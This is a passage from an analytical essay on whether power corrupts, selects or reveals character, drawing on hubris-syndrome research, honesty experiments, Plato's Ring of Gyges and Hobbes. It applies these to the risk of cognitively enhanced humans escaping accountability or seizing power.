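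Owen and Davidson also claimed that the syndrome usually fades once a leader loses power, but Owen's cases are mixed. He thought that Bush's hubris eased in retirement but that Blair seemed just as carried away three years after leaving office.

### Whether the syndrome is real

Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, assessed hubris syndrome using the five steps psychiatrists follow to validate a new diagnosis.

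- **Description.** Selten thought the original account very good but some of the signs too complicated. He proposed a simpler definition, in which great power or success makes a person grandiose and also irresponsible, impulsive, reckless or unable to plan. He required both parts because arrogant people do little harm unless they also lose their inhibitions.
- **Laboratory study.** Researchers have found that leaders whom they consider hubristic, including Thatcher and Blair, said "we" more often relative to "I", and software can pick out hubristic speech.
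- **Exclusion of other disorders.** Selten found it hard to separate the syndrome from narcissistic personality disorder, because hubristic leaders will not sit for an interview. For the same reason, nobody can check whether several psychiatrists examining the same leader would agree.
- **Follow-up.** Selten knew of no study that had tracked the syndrome over time. Anecdotes suggested to him that a lack of self-criticism often persists, which is some evidence against fading.
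- **Family study.** He considered this of little use, since great power rarely comes to more than one member of a family.

On this evidence Selten wanted psychiatrists to consider adopting the diagnosis, although three of his five steps had produced almost no data. Gerald Russell, a psychiatrist who reviewed the idea in 2011, thought the description might need more work first. An article in Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, casts doubt on how pure such a syndrome can be, because depression, mania, alcoholism and paranoia so often accompany it.

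Diagnosing leaders from biographies raises more basic problems. Owen and Davidson knew how each premiership had ended before they judged it, so a failed war could have affected how they interpreted a leader's earlier confidence. Owen had also led a rival party against Thatcher in the 1987 election. They warned against careless diagnosis at a distance, but all the diagnoses in their paper were made at a distance.

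The diagnosis also rests on few cases. Britain and the United States had about 36 heads of government between them in that century, and five received it. Suppose there is no syndrome, and each of the 14 signs appears independently in one leader in ten. About 13% of leaders would then meet the rule by chance, which is between four and five of the 36. The number of cases is therefore no evidence for the syndrome. This doesn't show that the five cases are accidents, because the real signs are surely not independent, and Owen and Davidson did more than count them. Owen defines a syndrome as symptoms that occur together more often than apart. To establish that these signs do, somebody would have to rate every leader on every sign, preferably without knowing whose record they were reading.

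The study also had no comparison group. Owen and Davidson rated only leaders who had reached the top, not the candidates those leaders defeated. Several of the signs, such as speaking as though one were the nation, can hardly appear in people without high office. The diagnostic rules require the signs to develop after the person gains power, and they exclude people with an earlier disorder. Everyone diagnosed will therefore seem to have been changed by power, even if power only let them show traits they already had.

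### What each explanation predicts

Corruption, selection and revelation lead to different expectations about a career, and the differences would show up at different times.

| Explanation | Before office | In office | After office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption: power changes people | No worse than comparable people | Conduct worsens with time and with the amount of power | The change lasts a while, then may fade |
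| Selection: power attracts worse people | Already worse than people who never sought office | About the same as before | About the same |
| Revelation: power lets people show what they were | Good where others are watching, worse where nobody is | Conduct worsens as soon as the checks weaken | Conduct improves as soon as the checks return |

Owen treats the syndrome's fading after a leader leaves office as one of its marks, but the fading is about equally consistent with power changing leaders and with power revealing them, because a person who no longer has an army to command can't start a reckless war. A clean record before office doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Owen says that hubristic leaders often gave voters and company boards no warning, and Selten adds that it is hard to win elections while showing exaggerated pride and contempt. That difficulty gives ambitious people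 a reason to hide those traits until they have won.

Power may also both change people and reveal them. *Power and Autistic Traits* suggests that power may strengthen tendencies that were already stronger than average. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership*, which looks for the roots of Hitler's, Putin's and Trump's conduct in their upbringing, describes power as awakening a narcissism that everyone has to some degree. Its method has the same weakness as diagnosis from biographies, since anyone who starts from a notorious adult can usually find something in the childhood that seems to explain them.

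### The sincere reformer

Yudkowsky's *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008), written years before he and Soares recommended enhancement, offers an evolutionary explanation of how an honest reformer might become a selfish ruler without having planned to. A tribal chief who uses his position to take more wives and give his own children more of the meat will leave more descendants, so over many generations people should come to want such things when they have the power to get them. But a candidate who announced these plans would find no supporters, and one who concealed them might give himself away, because people lie imperfectly. The candidate with the best prospects is a young man who honestly believes that the old chiefs are corrupt and that the tribe needs him in their place. His followers detect no deceit because he isn't lying, and he changes only once he has power and the temptations are real.

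On this account, nearly everyone had the selfish motive all along, but even they couldn't see it. Power therefore reveals the motive, surprising the person who has it as much as anyone else. A motive hidden in this way would also defeat the two most obvious ways of vetting an enhanced candidate, judging their sincerity and asking them to examine their own motives.

The story is plausible but hard to test, and it does not fit every tyrant. It predicts that powerful men will mostly pursue sex, luxury and advantages for their children. Hitler and Stalin seem to have used their near-total power mainly to gain more of it and to persecute supposed enemies. Mao fits the prediction somewhat better, but his worst decision was not self-indulgent. Selten describes how Mao, who knew nothing about farming or metallurgy, forced through the Great Leap Forward, a crash industrialisation that caused a famine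 and killed between 15 and 55 million people. A reader's comment on a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, suggests a different mechanism. Rulers have random ideas and come to think them good because their subordinates say so, which can lead to a much wider range of abuses than evolved appetites would.

Yudkowsky thinks that people can resist the temptations of power, but that we should be very sceptical of anyone who concludes that ethics requires them to seize it. Another reader points out that leaders who have begun to abuse their position may sincerely remember dozens of earlier occasions when they resisted. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans come "pre-aligned". Both views can hold if the enhanced researchers never have the kind of power that brings out a hidden motive, but then the outcome again depends mostly on the institution around them.

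### How selection can imitate corruption

A population can seem to show that power corrupts even though nobody in it has changed. Suppose that 10% of people are domineering and that a domineering person is five times as likely as anyone else to reach office. If p is the share of domineering people and k is their advantage, their share of offices is

share = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

which here is 0.5 / 1.4, or about 36%. An observer would find domineering people more than three times as common in office as outside it, and might conclude that office makes people domineering.

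Repeated selection has a much larger effect. If officeholders compete for a few higher posts and the domineering ones again have a fivefold advantage, they will hold about 74% of those posts. A third round would raise their share to 93%. A bias repeated at each step of a career can therefore leave few gentle people at the top.

A 2013 post on Econlib likewise argued that, other things equal, the American presidency attracts people who want to get away with bad things. One reader doubted that such people see their aims as bad. If he was right, voters could not screen them out by looking for insincerity, and selection would favour the sincere reformers Yudkowsky describes.

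### Studies that separate the explanations

Researchers can measure selection by testing people before they have any power. Hanna and Wang did this with university students in India in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017). The students played a private dice game for money, much like the one in the dominance studies, and the researchers identified probable cheats by their improbably high totals. They also gave the test to government nurses whose attendance they could check. Nurses with above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), so the dice game seems to predict dishonesty at work. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, while those with more generous preferences were less likely to want one.

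This is good evidence of selection, but the effect is small. If half of all students cheat and cheats are 6.3% more likely to apply, they make up only 51 or 52% of the applicants. Selection would need many more rounds, or a much stronger bias at the top, to produce the proportions in the worked example. The direction of the effect may depend on the country. Wang cautioned that the results do not necessarily apply outside India, and Sebastian Barfort and three colleagues found in a similar test in Denmark that the more honest students preferred public service. A government job appeals to people who want bribes if officials commonly take them. Otherwise, dishonest people can do better in other work.

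Hanna and Wang found that selecting applicants for ability would not change their average honesty. The private dice task predicted who wanted government work, but an explicit corruption game and questions about attitudes did not. People seem to reveal more about their honesty when they think nobody can catch them than when a test is obviously about honesty.

Heirs to a throne don't have to seek power, so they aren't selected for ambition. *Power tends to corrupt* describes research by the sociologists Pitirim Sorokin and Walter Lunden, who found that the most powerful rulers, including English kings, committed theft and murder far more often than ordinary citizens. This suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. But some kings had taken the throne by force, most lived among armed rivals, and an heir raised to expect obedience had been shaped by that expectation long before his coronation.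 Courts were also unlikely to try a king, so the crimes fit the view that power reveals character just as well as the view that it corrupts.

Close elections offer a cleaner comparison, because both candidates have been through the same selection and luck largely decides which of them gets power. The economists Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used this method in India, where candidates must declare their wealth. Winners' assets grew three to five percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up, and most of the difference came from winners who became ministers. In post-war Britain, the political scientists Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found that winning a seat roughly doubled the wealth that Conservative members of Parliament left at death but had no clear effect on the wealth of Labour members.

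Selection can't explain these gaps, since the winners and losers were alike beforehand. But wealth isn't the same as character, and much of the Conservatives' gain came from legal outside jobs. The British result does suggest that office affects people differently, because people with the same formal power but different contacts or scruples ended up in very different financial positions. Neither study can show whether office created the desire for money or only the opportunity to get it.

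To see whether a person changes, researchers need to follow the same individual over time. In *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022) counted how often each of four Hungarian prime ministers used "we" forms instead of "I" forms in 454 short and probably unscripted parliamentary remarks. Hungarian speakers often drop the pronoun and mark the person on the verb, so they counted both pronouns and verb endings. Two of the four served more than once.

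| Prime minister and term | "We" as a share of first-person pronouns | "We" as a share of first-person verb endings |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |

Both men said "we" much more in their second terms. Magyari and colleagues interpret this as growing hubris brought on by re-election, and they think Orbán's hubris stayed at its peak in his third term.

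The evidence is thin, though. Gyurcsány's first-term pronoun figure comes from 26 pronouns, only six of them plural. Orbán spent the eight years between his first two terms in opposition, so whatever changed his speech did not happen while he was governing. He then returned with a two-thirds majority, and the leader of a victorious party has ordinary reasons to say "we". High-status people in general use the word more, as the study acknowledges. If time in office steadily corrupted leaders, one would also expect a further rise in the third term, not a slight fall. The study is most useful as a model for others, because it compares each leader with himself, so differences between him and his rivals don't affect the result.

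Selten suggests following very successful young politicians and business people over many years, before and after they reach the top. Such a study could separate all three explanations if it also included private tests of honesty like Hanna and Wang's. Worse results at the start would point to selection, and good results that declined after people gained power would point to corruption. Poor private results in people with spotless public records would point to revelation.

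### Enhanced people under each explanation

Benson-Tilsen worries that the first people to take up enhancement may be unusually "transgressive", or ready to break norms. This is a concern about selection, so the formula for offices applies here too. Suppose 10% of people are transgressive, and in the first decade 30% of them use enhancement, compared with 10% of everyone else. A quarter of the first enhanced people would be transgressive. If almost everyone eventually used enhancement, the share would fall back to about 10%, which supports Benson-Tilsen's case for wide access. But by then the first users would have had years to gain influence, and if transgressive people were also keener to seek office, each promotion would raise their share again.

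Governments could be subject to the same bias. If most countries agreed to ban enhancement, those that still permitted it would tend to be the ones that disregard other agreements too. Benson-Tilsen supports the technology but collected these points as the worst that someone could say against it, and he warns that he doesn't believe all of them. Researchers could easily test the claim about who volunteers, long before anyone is greatly enhanced, by giving the private dice test to people who enquire about embryo selection and to similar people who don't.

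*HIA and X-risk part 2* also raises worries that are closer to corruption. Very intelligent people may become overconfident from always being the cleverest person present, and then stop listening to advice. They might also grow selfish or nihilistic if the rest of society persecuted them, though the cause would then be mistreatment rather than power. An early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members shared the same blind spots and seldom corrected each other.

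Great success might produce something like hubris even in people with no formal power. Diamandis and Bouras (2018), in *Hubris and Sciences*, describe "Nobelitis", in which Nobel Prize winners take on projects or posts that are beyond them, as if the prize had given them special powers. The article is an opinion piece without data, but it is relevant because Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an institution of brilliant and celebrated researchers. Selten notes that members of royal families treated power as a natural event rather than an achievement to be proud of. If the harm comes from pride in one's own success, people enhanced as embryos might be less vulnerable than adults who chose enhancement and then rose quickly, though a child brought up to feel superior could end up just as badly.

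If corruption is the main cause, sponsors would have to limit how much power an enhanced person holds and for how long, as countries do with term limits. Political leaders eventually leave office, and if Owen is right, their judgement often recovers afterwards. But an enhanced person who left a job would still have the ability that made them powerful, so they might never lose enough power for their judgement to recover.

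If power mainly reveals character, sponsors would need to learn how candidates behave when they believe nobody can find out. Hanna and Wang's dice test worked because students could lie about a roll that nobody else saw. A sufficiently clever candidate would realise that the researchers will compare the total with what chance predicts, and would report an honest score whatever their character.

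## The Ring of Gyges: how people act when they cannot be held to account

Long before experimenters had students roll dice in private to test their honesty, philosophers asked how people would behave if nobody could find out what they did. The best-known discussion is in Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, where Socrates and his companions argue about whether being just makes a person better off. In Book II, Plato's brother Glaucon argues against justice. He doesn't believe the argument, but he has never heard anyone refute it properly and wants Socrates to try.

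### Glaucon's argument

Glaucon begins with the origin of justice. People, he says, naturally think it good to wrong others and bad to be wronged, but being wronged does more harm than wronging others does good. Those who have experienced both, and are too weak to wrong others without being wronged themselves, therefore agree not to wrong one another. They make laws and call whatever the laws require just. Justice is a compromise between the best outcome, wronging others without penalty, and the worst, being wronged without being able to retaliate. Glaucon adds that a man strong enough to wrong others safely would be mad to accept this agreement.

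Glaucon then tells a story to show that people keep the bargain unwillingly. A shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia (Gyges or one of his ancestors, since the text is unclear) climbs into a chasm after an earthquake. Inside he finds a corpse in a hollow bronze horse and takes a gold ring from its finger. At the next meeting of the shepherds he happens to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and the others start talking about him as if he had left. Once he is sure that the ring makes him invisible, he arranges to be one of the messengers sent to the palace. There he seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

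Glaucon imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man, and predicts that nobody could tell their conduct apart. Both would take what they liked from the market, enter any house, and kill people or free them from prison at will. He infers that nobody is just by choice. People would think a man a fool if he wore the ring and took nothing that belonged to others, but they would praise him in public because they feared being wronged themselves.

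Finally, Glaucon removes reputation from the comparison. He imagines a perfectly unjust man whom everyone believes to be just, and who therefore enjoys wealth, friends and honours. He compares this man with a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who dies under torture. Socrates has to show that the just man has the better life.

Glaucon predicts that everyone would misuse the ring, which experiments can test. He also judges that misusing it would be in their interest, and philosophers have mostly argued about this second claim.

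### What Socrates and Hobbes replied

Socrates answers that injustice damages the person who commits it. He divides the soul into reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. In a just person, each part does its own work and reason governs. Injustice is conflict among the parts, and it harms the soul as disease harms the body. In Book X he concludes that a person should act justly with or without the ring.

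This reply would apply even if people were not roughly equal, since a superintelligence with a disordered soul would be as sick as anyone else. But it assumes that a person with an ordered soul will treat others well. The philosopher David Sachs objected in 1963 that Socrates never proves this, and only takes it for granted that such a person wouldn't steal a deposit or betray a friend. Someone whose reason fully controlled their appetites might still calmly decide that other people don't matter. Enhancement might improve self-control, and so prevent the recklessness that Owen saw in some leaders, without preventing this indifference to others.

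Some of Socrates' other arguments assume that people are roughly equal in power. In Book I he points out that even robbers must deal fairly with others in their gang, or they could never carry out a robbery, but this matters only to a robber who needs a gang. In Book IX he compares a tyrant to a slave-owner whom a god carries off to a desert with his slaves. With no neighbours to protect him, the owner has to flatter the slaves to stay alive, and the tyrant lives in the same fear. The comparison works because a tyrant's subjects could kill him if they acted together.

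Thomas Hobbes relied on equality openly. In *Leviathan* (1651) he answers a character he calls the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays. Hobbes replies that without a government to protect them, people can't survive by their own strength or cleverness and need allies. Nobody would knowingly accept an ally who thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers, so the Foole can stay in a group only while the others are mistaken about him. He may get away with it, but a sensible person wouldn't stake their life on other people's mistakes. In modern terms, betrayal pays only if

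G > p × L

where G is the gain, p is the chance that others find out, and L is what the betrayer loses if they do, including their future help.

L is large because, in Hobbes's view, nature made people so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plan or by joining with others. In a chapter on God's authority, he writes that if any man had held irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit. By Hobbes's own account, his reply to the Foole would not apply to a human-derived superintelligence that nobody could resist.

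A century later David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of ordinary humanity, but that justice would not apply between us and they could own no property. Unenhanced people might one day be in the position of Hume's creatures, depending entirely on someone else's sympathy.

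### Giving money away in secret

Economists have since tested how people act when nobody can see their choices. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that players in the dictator game give money away partly because the experimenter is watching. They ran a "double-blind" version that hid each player's decision from everyone, including the experimenter.

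In each session, fourteen people in one room received identical-looking envelopes. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. Each person opened their envelope inside a cardboard box, took out ten pieces of paper, in any mix of bills and slips, and sealed the rest for a stranger in another room, so all the sealed envelopes felt equally thick. A stranger who got only blank slips couldn't know whether someone had kept the money or there had never been any.

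Two-thirds of the 36 people who had money to divide gave nothing, and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two split the money equally, and one gave away nine dollars. In the ordinary version of the game, only about a third give nothing. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people are generous mainly because of what they think others expect of them.

In an anonymous dictator game, a third of the players still gave something. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that about 40% shared the money in a later, completely anonymous experiment. But when they had dictators earn the money by answering test questions, more than nine in ten anonymous dictators kept all of it. Hoffman and colleagues also found that people gave less when they had won the dictator's role in a quiz. This is a bad sign for enhancement, since an enhanced person could easily regard whatever their ability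 brought them as earned.

*Dictator games* (Engel 2011) combined more than a hundred experiments, most of them without such strict anonymity, and found that people gave away an average of 28% of the money. Zhang and Ortmann later rechecked Engel's results and found them robust, except that dictators gave significantly less when they could also take money from the other person. The shepherd's ring let him take as well as withhold, so experiments that only let people give probably make them look better than they would with a ring.

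### Lying in secret

Keeping ten dollars in a dictator game breaks no rule, but lying does. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of private reporting, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. The studies used games like Hanna and Wang's dice test, in which people can earn more by misreporting a result that nobody else saw.

If people report a die roll and receive that many dollars, an honest group will average $3.50 and a group in which everyone claims a six will average $6. Across all the studies, people took only 23% of what they could have gained by lying, which in this example would make the average about $4.09. Their reports changed little when the most they could gain rose from a few cents to $50, and they didn't lie more when they repeated the task.

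Glaucon's prediction that everyone would cheat is therefore wrong, at least for modest sums. But the same average could arise if everyone lied a little, or if nearly a quarter of people lied as much as possible and the rest were honest. The second possibility would be much less reassuring to someone choosing whom to enhance.

People also seem to overestimate how dishonest others are. *Essays in Moral Decisions* (Martuza, 2024) reports 31 results from 8,127 people who could cheat without any risk of detection and who guessed how many others would cheat. On average, their guesses were 14 percentage points too high. The same mistake may partly explain Glaucon's pessimism.

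Abeler and colleagues also ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why they are honest. In one, participants drew a winning or losing outcome from an urn. When the researchers raised the proportion of winning outcomes from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won looks less suspicious when wins are common. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see the true result but could not connect it to a named person. People lied significantly less, even though there was no penalty for being caught.

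The explanation that best fitted all the results has two parts. People dislike lying, and they also dislike giving others reason to think they have lied. Adding both to Hobbes's calculation, someone will do wrong only if

G > p × L + k × q + c

where q is how likely others think it is that the person did it, k is how much that suspicion bothers them, and c is how much they mind doing the wrong thing itself. In the die-rolling studies p is zero, because nobody can prove a lie, but q isn't, since the researcher may well wonder about a six. A perfect ring would make both zero and leave only c. The die-rolling studies therefore probably overstate how honest people would be with a real ring.

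Some evidence suggests that c grows with the harm. Alain Cohn and three colleagues handed more than 17,000 "lost" wallets to staff at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. About 40% of the staff contacted the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51% did when it held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, 72% did. Larger sums were more tempting, but keeping them would also have made the staff feel more like thieves. However, a wallet has an obvious owner, whereas the harm a powerful person does is often spread over many people they will never meet.

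### Making powerful people answer for their decisions

Few participants in these experiments had any power over others outside the laboratory, but researchers have also varied the scrutiny that officials and leaders face. The economist Benjamin Olken studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for some villages to know in advance that they would be audited. Engineers then dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending that went missing was about eight percentage points lower in the villages expecting an audit.

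That is a substantial effect on real officials, but a good deal of money still disappeared. The officials also gave more jobs on the projects to their relatives, which auditors found harder to object to. These were ordinary village leaders, and someone much cleverer could presumably find such gaps in the checks faster.

Accountability also restrained leaders in laboratory studies. Diana Rus and two colleagues reported in 2012 that powerful leaders took less for themselves when they expected to have to justify their decisions. Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau found in 2013 that power made people more willing to take selfish risks with other people's money. They also found that requiring these people to explain how they had reached a decision restrained them more than judging them on its outcome.

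In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock listed the conditions under which it makes people think more carefully and self-critically. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, and they should not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. If an enhanced researcher explained a new theory of AI alignment to ordinary officials, the officials would be poorly informed, and the researcher might be able to guess very accurately what they wanted to hear.

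It is still unclear whether power makes people care less about their reputation. Two experiments with about 300 participants each used methods meant to make people feel more powerful, one the usual exercise of recalling a time when they had power and the other a word puzzle. Neither method worked, so the experiments could not properly test the idea. Participants who happened to feel more powerful cared about their reputation as much as the rest did.

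### How a superhuman mind could work like a ring

Accountability requires other people to see what someone does, understand it, judge it and penalise it. The shepherd's ring stopped people from seeing what he did, so they could not understand, judge or penalise it either. A great gain in intelligence could weaken those last three steps even if the person remained entirely visible.

If an enhanced investor published every trade, regulators might still be unable to tell whether the trades reflected a brilliant forecast or a slow attempt to gain control of the food supply. If they suspected an attempt at control, they would have to convince a court that understood even less than they did. By the time the purpose became clear, the investor might control so much of what people need that nobody would dare impose a penalty.

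In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen calls this weakening of society's methods "intrinsic regulatory escape" because it would follow from enhanced people being unusual, even if they didn't try to evade anyone. He includes it in a list of possible harms, not all of which he endorses. He adds that existing arguments for caution were written to persuade ordinary minds and may fail to persuade extraordinary ones. Enhanced people may also find society so badly run that they think it needs an urgent and reckless shake-up. People without enhancement might stop pressing their opinions because they feel they no longer have any effect, and society might trust the enhanced too readily.

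Benson-Tilsen also compares the contest between AI researchers and regulators with tax evasion and media piracy, where a modest improvement in evaders' methods can overwhelm enforcement. The formula above works the same way. Suppose a fraud would bring in $100,000 and being caught would cost $10 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is $500,000, so someone who cared only about money would not commit it. If greater ability cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $50,000, and the fraud would become worthwhile to the same person with the same motives.

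People are poor at spotting lies even among their equals. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the judgements of more than 24,000 people and found that they told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People mostly catch liars later, through records, witnesses and stories that don't fit together. An enhanced person would gain little from a better poker face, but a great deal from foreseeing which records investigators would compare.

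Still, people can often judge a result without following the reasoning behind it. A patient can tell whether a drug worked, and an accountant can count the money left in the bank. Ordinary people could therefore still check an enhanced person where harm shows up quickly and can be undone. They would have the most trouble with plans whose harm is delayed or irreversible, and the harm from a takeover could be both.

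Lower levels of amplification would only partly shield a person from being held to account. Colleagues could still follow much of what the person did, and even someone cleverer than Einstein couldn't do a year's scheming overnight, as a sped-up upload could.

### Needing other people

Hobbes's calculation includes the loss of other people's help, and some writers think the need for that help has restrained powerful people more than the fear of punishment has. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter argues that most conquerors had practical reasons for getting along with at least some people. Hitler murdered millions of people but protected his inner circle because he needed it to stay in power. The commenter thinks that if Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, such as obedient AI systems, he might have killed more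 than 95% of humanity.

Hume had made a similar observation about government. He wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards like men, by keeping their good opinion. Even Glaucon's shepherd, who could make himself invisible, needed the queen's help to kill the king.

Such dependence protects only the people whose help a ruler needs. Past rulers usually needed at least an army, tax collectors and enough farmers to feed them, so they had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive but not to treat them well. An enhanced human with a biological body would still need people to grow food, run power stations and make computer chips. The danger grows as machines become able to do this work, and it would be greatest from an upload that could also copy itself, because it would not need human assistants for intellectual work either.

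Another participant in the same discussion thinks that a ruler who didn't need anyone's labour would still want people around. The participant argues that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want concerns others, whether they want to be loved or to have everyone cower before them, and doubts that an imitation would satisfy them. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a human ruler to exterminate everyone, but it doesn't give much reason to expect kindness, because a dictator who wants an audience can get one by terror.

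The commenter who raised the example of Hitler also questions whether a ruler's need for human company would last. AI companions might one day be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any person, and an uncaring ruler might come to prefer them. He also doubts that having enough would make a ruler generous, since most people in rich countries already have more than they need but keep seeking more and give little to strangers. His opponent replies that even a wretched world under a tyrant could one day improve, whereas extinction is permanent. They agree that such a ruler might be terrible and disagree mainly about whether anyone would outlive the tyranny.

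A human-derived superintelligence might still need other people's company after it no longer needed their help. It would then have a reason to care what they thought of it, so k in the formula would stay above zero. But it would also be very good at managing what they thought.

### Larger stakes and other rings

The largest possible gain in the die-rolling studies was $50, and the data can't safely be extended much further. When Abeler and colleagues compared treatments within the same study, each extra dollar at stake moved reports 0.3% of the way from complete honesty to complete dishonesty. If that continued in a straight line, everyone would lie as much as possible once about $255 was at stake. When they compared different studies, larger stakes went with slightly more honesty, which would mean people never reach complete dishonesty, however high the stakes. Both effects are too small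 to be much of a guide to what someone would do for a kingdom.

The experiments also tempt people to do something they know is selfish. The cost c depends on recognising an act as wrong, so it could fall to zero for someone who sincerely believed that seizing power was the only way to save lives. A person who wouldn't lie about a die roll for $50 might lie to a government for the sake of humanity without guilt. Yudkowsky's sincere young reformer would probably pass all of these tests.

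Cognitive enhancement would be much less useful for escaping accountability if other people were enhanced too. Wide access would let enhanced people keep one another in check, provided they don't form the kind of close community that Benson-Tilsen fears. Institutions could try to preserve some rivalry among them.

Glaucon's account of justice implies that enhanced people would agree not to wrong one another, because each could suffer wrong in return. They would have no such reason to bargain with unenhanced people, who could not offer or threaten anything comparable. The enhanced could keep every promise among themselves and still treat everyone else as they pleased, unless some of them cared about ordinary people for other reasons or needed their votes or labour to compete with one another.

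## Does greater intelligence bring better character?

Enhanced people who no longer needed anyone else would treat ordinary people well only if they wanted to. One hope is that greater intelligence would make them want to, because intelligent people can foresee more of the consequences of cruelty and should find it harder to believe convenient falsehoods about its victims. High intelligence can in principle coexist with bad goals, but in humans it might still tend to bring better ones.

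### The case against raising intelligence alone

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer without making them morally better would raise the risk of catastrophe. The bioethicist John Harris set out their argument before attacking it. As Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes them, they make five claims:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
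2. Scientific progress, which cleverer people would speed up, gives small groups and even individuals the power to harm millions.
3. In a huge population, some people will be bad enough to use that power unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet bring about so large a moral improvement, and nobody is likely to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until moral enhancement catches up.

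Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu used "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, with drugs or genetic changes if upbringing was not enough. They thought it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their fear that "a single satanic character" might soon be able to end all life on Earth.

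Even if very few people would use a weapon that could kill everyone, the danger is large when many people can make one. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, the chance that at least one person would do so is about 0.1% when a thousand people can make it and 63% when a million can. Halving everyone's willingness would lower the 63% only to 39%. Harris objects that Persson and Savulescu want to eliminate a risk that a single person can create, using a remedy that would at best make such people rarer.

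This argument counts against enhancement even if every enhanced person has an excellent character. A blameless enhanced scientist might publish a discovery that someone of ordinary ability then misuses.

Benson-Tilsen starts from the same premise, that harm is easier than help, but concludes that extra brainpower would mostly benefit constructive projects. The disagreement depends on what now limits mass murder. If the people who want to commit it lack only knowledge, cleverer people might supply that knowledge. Extra knowledge would make less difference if few people want to commit mass murder, or if most of them fail for other reasons.

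### Harris's reply and the answer to it

Harris denies that harming people is easier than helping them. In December 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved most of the 290 people on board within minutes. Vaccination also saves lives quickly once a vaccine exists. Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that the passenger could save so many people only because somebody else had put them in danger. Any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly every card is in place, so removing one can bring it down. Their argument is stronger, though Harris is right that a rare opportunity to help can be very large.

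Harris's other objections are stronger. Many disasters come from incompetence, which clearer thinking ought to reduce. Delay also does harm, because people die every day of diseases that faster science might have cured. Above all, he thinks education and better reasoning are the only methods of moral improvement shown to work. Prejudice usually includes factual beliefs, such as that members of some group are dangerous, and people can learn that these are false. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the last hundred years. A drug that dulled hostile feelings might also dull some that morality requires, such as anger at someone who tortured a person we love.

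Persson and Savulescu accept that reasoning helps but deny that it is enough. They suspect that opposition to racism often hides a hostility that returns when resources run short, and they point to the violence in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also cite Harris's concession that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Failing to do what one knows is right is a problem of motivation, and Persson and Savulescu see no reason to expect greater intelligence to fix it.

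They also say that Harris misread them as wanting to hold back cognitive enhancement. They had called it worse in one respect, not worse overall, and they say that finding a safe way to improve people's motives would take a great deal of science. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese object to the 2008 argument on the same grounds, saying that delaying cognitive enhancement could delay moral enhancement too.

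The later exchanges narrowed the dispute. Persson and Savulescu (2016) wrote in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that effective moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguished an intervention that improves a person's morality from one that only makes the person more eager to be moral. The distinction matters for an enhanced person because Yudkowsky's sincere young reformer is already eager to be moral. More eagerness would make him more dangerous if his beliefs were wrong. Better reasoning, however, would do little to improve someone who understood other people's suffering and didn't mind it.

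### Cooperation between clever players

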